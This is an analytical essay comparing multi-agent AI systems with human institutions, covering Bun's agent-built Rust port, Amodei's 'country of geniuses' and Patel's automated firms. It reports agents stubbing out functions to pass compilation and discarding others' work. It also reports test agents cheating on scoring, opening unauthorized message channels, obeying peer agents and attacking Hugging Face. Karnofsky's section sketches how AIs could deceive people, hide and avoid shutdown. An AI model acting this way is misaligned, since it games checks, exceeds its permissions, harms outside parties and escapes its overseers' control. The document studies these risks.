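| Pass the tests | by test file | the existing tests pass |

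The first attempt at translating all the files went wrong within minutes. The agents shared one working folder, and some ran commands that set aside or discarded other agents' unfinished changes. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies of the code. Later, when he told agents to make everything compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders. He changed the reviewers' instructions so they would reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours. In both cases he corrected the process instead of the code, much as a factory manager would.

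Translating the files took about two of the 11 days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* At that point nothing worked. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and after the agents had fixed those, 972 test files failed in the first full run. Two days later, 23 failed. Translation took about 18 per cent of the time, close to the sixth of a schedule that Brooks gave to writing code. Even with 64 agents, most of the time went on making the pieces work together.

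### Why a port divides well

Writing a new program requires many decisions that affect everyone working on it. Bun's agents were porting an existing program, whose design began with one person, so nearly all of those decisions had already been made. An agent translating one file could see exactly what the file had to do and how other files would use it, without asking what the other 63 agents were doing. The 150 people who wrote the specifications for OS/360 had no such program to copy, and their work was inconsistent.

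The tests also made it easy to tell good work from bad, and they did most of that judging automatically. Large groups struggle when nobody can recognize a good contribution. The tests were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On one system they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Each failure gave an agent a specific problem to work on, and the agent could see for itself whether the fix had worked.

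Some parts of the job still could not be divided. The Zig code was a single unit, but Sumner wanted about 100 Rust packages, and pieces of code that depended on each other in a circle could not go in separate packages. Agents could not work on the packages separately until each piece had been assigned to one, so he ran one workflow to write the plan and another to carry it out.

The result seems to have held up. In July Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside the released version of Claude Code, which shows that it was already using the new Bun. Sumner reports that the port introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed, and that the new version fixes 128 bugs from the old one.

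Most of the 19 faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, every version of the Zig program ran a step placed inside a safety check, but Rust leaves that kind of check out of finished programs, so the step was lost. Two reviewers running on the same model as the writer could easily miss the same faults the writer missed, as one would expect when errors are correlated.

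One agent could probably have done the port, given enough time, because the files were separate and it could have translated them one by one with the same guide. The 64 agents worked for at most 64 × 11 = 704 agent-days, so one agent at the same pace would have needed almost two years. It might have been quicker, because the 64 often waited for an overloaded disk. But Bun would have kept changing in that time, and the agent would have had to keep up. Sumner says the realistic alternative was not to port Bun at all. Speed can therefore decide whether a job gets done, even if one member could do every part of it.

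The agents had limited time and could probably take in only part of the program at once. They had enough skill for the task, since the same model could translate a file, review it and fix it. The port used around 79 billion tokens, most of them text that the agents reread, and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. That is about 78,000 tokens for each of the million lines added. Cursor reported using "trillions" of tokens, and two trillion for a million lines would be about 25 times as many per line. The companies may count tokens differently, but the port also began with an existing design and a good set of tests, which should save much of the work.

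### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents organized themselves without permission while OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of computer security tasks. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but some found a way to leave each other messages. Over several days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an unauthorized attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

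These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. The records were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. They warned that these agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well coordinated the attackers were.

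About 95 per cent of the participants were copies of one internal research model. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a general way to get a passing score anyway. They therefore shared a goal that nobody had assigned to them as a group.

Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Messages that shared information or ideas outnumbered questions and requests by about two to one, and coordination messages by about ten to one. New arrivals often understood very terse messages immediately, which METR thought might be because they were copies of the same model doing similar work. If so, copies may need less effort to communicate than people with different training do.

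Sharing notes also helped new agents get started with less work. The agent that started the main board had little of its budget left when another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The first agent sent the second a file of its findings, and the second could skip some investigations that others had already done.

The second agent became one of the main coordinators. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active, and agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. When METR traced 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that led back to this coordinator. But no single agent was in charge, and other coordinators appeared during the attack and gave agents separate "lanes" to work on.

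The agents also invented conventions as they went along:

- "HOLD" asked others to leave something alone, and "VETO" blocked a proposed action
- an "owner" had responsibility for a shared file or tool
- personal mailboxes kept replies out of the main list, which had become too long to read easily
- digital signatures let an agent prove who had written a message, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name.

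These conventions worked unevenly. When the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored a copy. The owner later returned and thanked it. But a different agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto on a riskier plan, and went ahead when nobody replied. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Agents duplicated each other's work, and some ignored requests to pause.

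Some agents acted more selflessly than those that withheld information in the sharing game. They ran experiments that mainly helped others and could ruin their own chance of success. Coordinators appointed "recruiters" to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to take such risks, sometimes with considerable pressure.

An instruction from another agent could also override an agent's own judgement. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had decided it should not act on an outside company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission, which the other agent had no authority to give. Other agents refused to take part, and some argued against particular tactics. But METR found that over 90 per cent of 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack.

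### What the group added

OpenAI says the agents amplified their abilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached by itself, but it did not run the experiments that would settle this. It also could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

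One fairly clear case of reach involves experiments that could produce useful information only after the agent running them had finished or broken its own run. A lone agent could not have learned from the result, however much time it had, because its run would already have ended. Other agents could read the result on the board and continue.

The attack itself looks more like a search in which one success is enough. METR traces the attack's main advances to a few individual agents, whose discoveries hundreds of others then reproduced or built on. Having so many agents made it more likely that one of them would find each next step, and it divided the follow-up work among them. One of those few agents might have completed the whole sequence alone with a much larger budget, but nobody has tested this.

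These agents were individually limited only in some respects. A typical agent's record ran to many millions of tokens, compared with the 4,800 tokens of reasoning in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. OpenAI found that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning effort drove most of the incident. They lacked information that other agents had, and some were running out of budget, but several could find serious security flaws alone. The incident is therefore poor evidence about what a crowd of weak agents could do.

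Adding more agents also did not help with the impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among them. Most of the agents had already obtained the answer to their task by cheating. But hundreds of agents had read the same published paper and wrongly concluded that the scoring would also check how they had found the answer, so they spent days looking for a way around that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

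## The "country of geniuses in a datacenter" compared with human institutions

The phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, used it to sum up what he meant by "powerful AI". He had in mind a model with these properties:

- it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics and engineering
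- it can do anything a person can do from a computer, including giving people directions
- it can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks
- it has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment
- the computers that trained it can run millions of instances of it, each thinking roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person
- the instances can work separately or all work together "in the same way humans would collaborate", perhaps with some groups trained for particular jobs.

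If AI instances collaborate only as people do, a country of them would have the kinds of problems that delayed OS/360 and misled China's grain planners. But copies of one model may avoid some of those problems and have others that people do not.

In a second essay, from January 2026, Amodei gave the country 50 million members (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*). He thought it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to.

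Even a much smaller country of one million instances, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, would do ten million person-years of thinking in a year. At that rate it would match the total labour of the Manhattan Project, about 200,000 person-years, in about a week. But much of that labour was construction, which a datacenter cannot do.

### Where more intelligence stops helping

Amodei did not expect the country to transform the world within days. He borrowed the economic idea that adding more of one thing helps little when something else has run short. For example, an air force with no spare planes gains little by hiring more pilots.

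Amodei listed five things that would hold back even very intelligent AI. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, so experiments on them take time. Some fields lack data, such as particle physics, where accelerators produce too little to choose between theories. Chaotic systems are hard for anyone to predict. Laws and people's habits slow the use of new inventions. AI also cannot change the laws of physics. He expected AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments.

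Amodei was more optimistic about discovery in biology. He estimated that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thought that having many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. A few people make most of them, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could edit genes with it.

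This argument is plausible, but hindsight makes it look stronger than it is. A use for CRISPR seems obvious now because someone found it, and nobody lists the bacterial oddities that turned out to have no use. The same people may also succeed repeatedly because early success brings them money and good students.

*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American policy group EIG, raises a different doubt. Economic models usually predict that more researchers will produce more growth, but the world has already added many researchers, and EIG expects new ideas to keep running into barriers when people try to use them.

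### Hundreds of millions of human-level copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems about as capable as people could overpower humanity through numbers alone, without being geniuses.

His argument relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. If, in round figures, training takes 10^30 calculations and one copy needs 10^14 a second, or about 3 × 10^21 a year, the computation used in training could run about 300 million copies for a year.

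Karnofsky used estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and arrived at several hundred million copies. That is over 1,000 times the number of Google employees, over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, which might raise their number to billions.

The estimate depends heavily on how much computation each copy needs. If each needed 100 times as much as in the example above, there would be only 3 million copies, which is still more than the number of people Walmart employs.

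A more serious gap is that Karnofsky assumed the copies would coordinate. He stated this assumption openly, because he wanted to know who would win such a conflict before asking whether it would happen. But large institutions struggle to coordinate, so comparing the number of copies with the number of soldiers in an army assumes that the copies are organized at least as well as the army. *analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objects that the argument leaves out geopolitics and the messiness of real events.

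### A company staffed by copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, made the most detailed case that copies of an AI would organize themselves better than people do. He imagined AI systems that can do almost anything a person can. A company with such systems could copy its best engineer a million times, or copy a whole team that had worked well together. Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out copies of itself and later absorb what they had learned.

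Patel was only "25% sure" that this roughly describes how such firms will work. In his picture, AI workers can be copied, distilled into smaller specialists, merged, scaled up and evolved. If all five advantages had to hold, and they were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 76 per cent to give 25 per cent overall. Some are probably much more likely than others, so it makes sense to compare AI groups with human institutions one property at a time.

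### Hiring and training

New programmers on OS/360 had to learn about the project from people who already had work to do. Copies of a model arrive with their general skills, so they only have to learn the particular job.

Instances could also read a project's documentation quickly. OS/360's five-foot workbook would have been about 15,000 sheets of ordinary paper. By Amodei's estimate, models read a page in a couple of seconds, so one instance could read the workbook in about eight hours. A person who took two minutes a page would need 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks. But an instance might not be able to hold that much text at once, and would then have to rely on notes.

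An even larger saving comes from copying an agent after it has read the material. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) point out in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that agents can "fork", or split into two versions that both continue from the same point. One agent could spend eight hours learning a project, and a thousand copies could then start work knowing everything it knew, which no human organization has been able to do.

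Brooks's law should therefore be much weaker for copies. It may not disappear, because somebody still has to divide the job again each time the group grows, and the number of independent pieces still limits how many workers can be useful.

### Communication

Patel expected "approximately no miscommunication" among copies, because they could exchange their internal representations directly instead of using words. The terse messages of the agents that attacked Hugging Face gave some support to this idea, but those agents still duplicated work.

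Better messages still take time to read. If a million instances each sent headquarters a 100-word report every day, one day's reports would fill about 200,000 pages. At two seconds a page, one instance would need more than four and a half days to read them. Many instances could read them in parallel, but they would then have to combine what they had read, which is the same problem on a smaller scale.

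Human institutions deal with this by simplifying. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* describes markets, bureaucracies and AI models as systems that reduce complicated situations to manageable summaries. A summary can leave out something important even if it is transmitted without error. Patel acknowledged in a footnote that limiting messages to short pieces of text might even help, because the sender then has to work out what matters.

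The lessons of human institutions partly apply to copies of an AI. The copies may lose less information than people do when they pass a message along a chain, and in Williamson's model of control loss, a small improvement in accuracy allows a much larger organization. But a large group of copies would probably still need something like managers.

### Do copies have a principal-agent problem?

Patel claims that a firm of copies would have "no principal-agent problem", because every manager would pursue only the company's profits and have the judgement to know what mattered. If true, this would be a large advantage. China's county officials exaggerated harvests partly to protect themselves and win promotion, and Parkinson's official A wanted subordinates but no rivals. A copy with no career to protect might not have these motives.

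However, two copies can have the same character and still want different things. Two copies of Garry Kasparov playing each other at chess would each want to win. Likewise, if a company tells every instance to finish its own task, the instances have different aims even though they received the same instruction. Some of the agents translating Bun discarded other agents' unfinished work while trying to complete their own.

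Copies of the same model sometimes fail to cooperate even when they have a common aim, as OpenAI's o3 did in the information-sharing game. Later models may cooperate better.

Copies can also agree with each other without agreeing with their owner. The copies that attacked Hugging Face cooperated fairly well toward a goal that OpenAI had not given them, and their agreement made the problem worse for the company. In a human conspiracy, someone with different values may object or tell the police. Copies are less likely to differ from each other in their values, although some of the agents at Hugging Face refused to take part.

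Patel accepts part of this objection. He expects an "intensified principal-agent problem" between the AI workers, who would know everything about the company, and the human shareholders, who would know almost nothing. This exception matters much more than the rule, at least for safety, because anyone else trying to control the firm would be in the same position as the shareholders.

His claim therefore does not hold as he stated it. Copying should remove disagreements caused by workers' different characters, but not those caused by their different tasks or information. Copying alone also does not make the copies want what their owner wants.

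Evans and colleagues suggest controlling large groups of agents through institutions instead of relying on each agent's good character. A courtroom works because the judge, lawyers and jury have defined roles that stay the same whoever fills them. This is sensible, but a courtroom also benefits from different people filling those roles. If the judge and both lawyers were copies of one model, they might all miss the same flaw in the evidence.

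### Making the same mistakes

Patel also argued that larger populations produce more ideas, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on how societies become "collective brains". But a million copies of one model vary much less than a human population, whose members differ in experience and abilities. In controlled experiments, the correlation among copies was very high.

Having similar members limits some kinds of work much more than others. In the earlier example, the quality of people's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20. A perfect judge choosing from a million independent ideas would, on average, get one of quality 197. If the quality of any two members' ideas had a correlation of 0.5, the best of the million would average only about 169, the same as the best from about 2,000 independent people. With a correlation of 0.9, the best idea from a million copies would be no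 better on average than the best from ten independent people.

A correlation of 0.5 would hurt a vote far more than a search, because voting relies on errors cancelling out, whereas a search needs only one success. A million copies voting or averaging their estimates would be only as accurate as two independent members. The country of geniuses should therefore be better at searching for proofs, which it can check, than at answering questions whose answers nobody can verify.

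Developers can try to add variety. Amodei suggested training groups of instances for different tasks, and a single instance can also produce several points of view. Evans and colleagues report that models such as DeepSeek-R1 simulate debates while they reason, and that encouraging more of this could raise accuracy. But a model that argues with itself may still hold the same false belief on both sides. Nobody knows how much independence a developer could get from one model without making it less capable.

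### Memory and forgetting

A saved model does not retire or lose its skills through lack of practice. In the formula for organizational forgetting, a company could keep 100 per cent of the experience stored in the model from month to month. It could restart the model after ten years with the same skill, an option FOGBANK's makers did not have.

Saving a model would also preserve skills that nobody had noticed or written down, but not the equipment or materials the model had used.

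What an instance learns during a job disappears when the instance stops, unless someone saves its state or it leaves good notes. Cursor's agents needed fresh starts because they drifted off course on long runs, so a developer may not want to keep one instance running forever. Notes and procedures written for an old model may also work less well when a company replaces it with a better one.

Patel answers that the central model would absorb everything its copies had learned. The closest precedent he offers is Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of cars. Those records all concern much the same task, whereas a company's copies would learn thousands of different jobs. It is unclear whether one model could take in all of that without losing other skills or picking up its copies' mistakes.

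### Copying a good organization

General Motors struggled to copy a car plant that it half owned. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, sees this as a general problem for companies. Evolution needs variation, selection, and accurate copying. Companies vary, and bad ones go bankrupt, but a successful company cannot clone itself. If it could, he argues, today's businesses might all be descendants of one extremely efficient company from 50 years ago.

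A simple calculation shows why accurate copying matters. Suppose that companies' productivity averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and that only the most productive tenth start new companies. These parent companies average about 135. If the new companies inherit everything that made their parents productive, they will also average about 135. If they inherit only a tenth of the advantage, they will average 103.5.

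Companies can copy themselves to some extent, so Gwern is wrong if he means that they can't do it at all. *Selection pressures on company behaviour* (2018) argues that company cultures reproduce when employees leave to join or start other companies, and that success then selects among those cultures. Toyota also repeated much of its success at new plants, though it needed large numbers of experienced trainers to do so. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* makes the related point that competition among things that reproduce is not enough to produce evolution.

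An organization of AI agents should be much easier to copy than a human one, because nearly all of it consists of a model, instructions and code. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) cites a project by Lysenko that sets up a "software factory", an organized group of coding agents, from a single prompt. Easy setup does not prove that an arrangement works well, but if one does, another company could have it running the same day.

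Perfect copying also has a drawback, since selection cannot favor one organization over another if they are identical. An AI company would have to vary its copies deliberately and find out which did best. Gwern emphasizes, and Patel agrees, that any internal measure of success can go wrong, so something outside the company, such as its profits, has to correct it. But profits are slow and noisy feedback, and they would not fall when a firm harmed people who are not its customers.

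Even so, human institutions are probably least useful as evidence about how quickly an effective team of AI agents can be copied. A government that found one such team could make a thousand copies of it long before Toyota could have trained the staff for a second plant.

### Physical work

Most of the Manhattan Project's labour went into building and running factories, and the AI country would at first be unable to do such physical work itself. It could direct people, as a senior scientist directs graduate students, or control robots. In either case, its faster thinking would not speed up physical processes such as the setting of concrete.

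If a project takes one year of thinking and two years of building, making the thinking 100 times as fast cuts the total from three years to just over two. Making it a million times as fast would save only a few more days. Building in parallel or using a better design might shorten the building time, but the lesson from human institutions largely carries over.

The AIs might design machines that untrained people or simple robots could run, as the experts did at Y-12, and Amodei thinks they could eventually design their own robots. Until they had enough robots, the country's output in the physical world would depend on how many people were willing and able to work for it.

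### Other people's cooperation

The thousand officers of the Indian Civil Service could govern only because Indian police, soldiers and clerks obeyed them. Similarly, a datacenter needs electricity, spare parts, technicians and a company to pay its bills. People could in principle defeat a hostile group of AIs by switching off the computers.

Karnofsky did not find this very reassuring. He thought the AIs could recruit human allies with money, threats, lies or genuine promises, and rent property and computers in those people's names. They might also make a company's records look normal while using its computers for themselves. If they hid in several places, people might not know what to switch off. He expected some warning signs, but compared the situation to a revolution, in which people can move from grumbling to fighting quickly once they see a chance of success.

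As in British India, some people's cooperation would matter much more than others'. The most important people might be datacenter engineers, bank staff who notice odd payments, and soldiers. They can refuse to cooperate only if they know whom they are working for.

AI agents also depend less on consent than colonial officials did, since they can sometimes break into the systems they need, as at Hugging Face. If companies and governments replace police, clerks and engineers with AI, there will be fewer people whose refusal would matter. The lesson from human institutions applies now, but it will apply less as AI does more of the work.

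### More code but not much more software

Software development offers early evidence of what happens when AI speeds up only part of a job. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier.

Developers who had adopted every kind of tool made 180 per cent more commits (saved batches of changes to a program) and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but published only 30 per cent more releases. The gap was wider for agents that work alongside a developer, which raised lines of code by 741 per cent and releases by 20 per cent.

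Demirer and colleagues blamed human bottlenecks, since people still had to review changes and decide what to release. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This elasticity measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. At 0, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

A simplified version of their model shows how severe the limit can be. Let X be the amount of code, H the human effort at the next stage, and Y the finished output, with code and effort weighted equally. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

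Y = (0.5 × X^(−3) + 0.5 × H^(−3))^(−1/3).

If code (X) and human effort (H) both start at 1, finished output (Y) is also 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises Y to 1.21. However much code the agents write, Y can't exceed 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26, a gain of 26 per cent. The ceiling would be higher if human effort had a smaller weight.

More releases did not lead to more use either. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The researchers could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or people were slow to discover them.

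This study has limits as evidence about a fully automated firm. It did not measure code quality directly, and it left out software that companies write for their own use. Its release figures also exclude any effect of fully autonomous agents, because those agents cannot publish releases themselves, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*. If AI took over reviewing and releasing as well, the bottleneck might move to another stage or disappear, though finding customers would still take time. The port of Bun was faster partly because tests did much of the checking that people would otherwise have done.

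### What the word "geniuses" assumes

Amodei's "country of geniuses" has a great many members, all working at high speed and more talented than any Nobel Prize winner. If it turned out to be dangerous, nobody could tell from that alone whether the danger came from its size, because a single such member working at 100 times human speed might also be dangerous.

His argument about biology even counts against relying on large numbers of researchers. If a few exceptional people make most of the important discoveries because of their skill, millions of less able researchers might not make them. Someone who accepts that argument has less reason to fear a country of mediocre scientists than a country of geniuses.

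Karnofsky's copies are closer to the case of many limited members, since he assumed abilities no better than a human's. But he also thought they might have the skills of unusually well-paid scientists, engineers and traders. Such copies are limited in time and sometimes knowledge, but most people would not call them weak. We can learn little from his argument about hundreds of millions of copies that each make frequent mistakes and can't carry out a long task.

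A real country of 50 million ordinary people can be dangerous, but it has land, factories and an army, and its people differ, so it can put exceptional ones in charge of the work that needs them. Fifty million copies of an average person would include nobody exceptional. They could still answer letters, search documents and make many attempts at a problem whose solution is easy to check.
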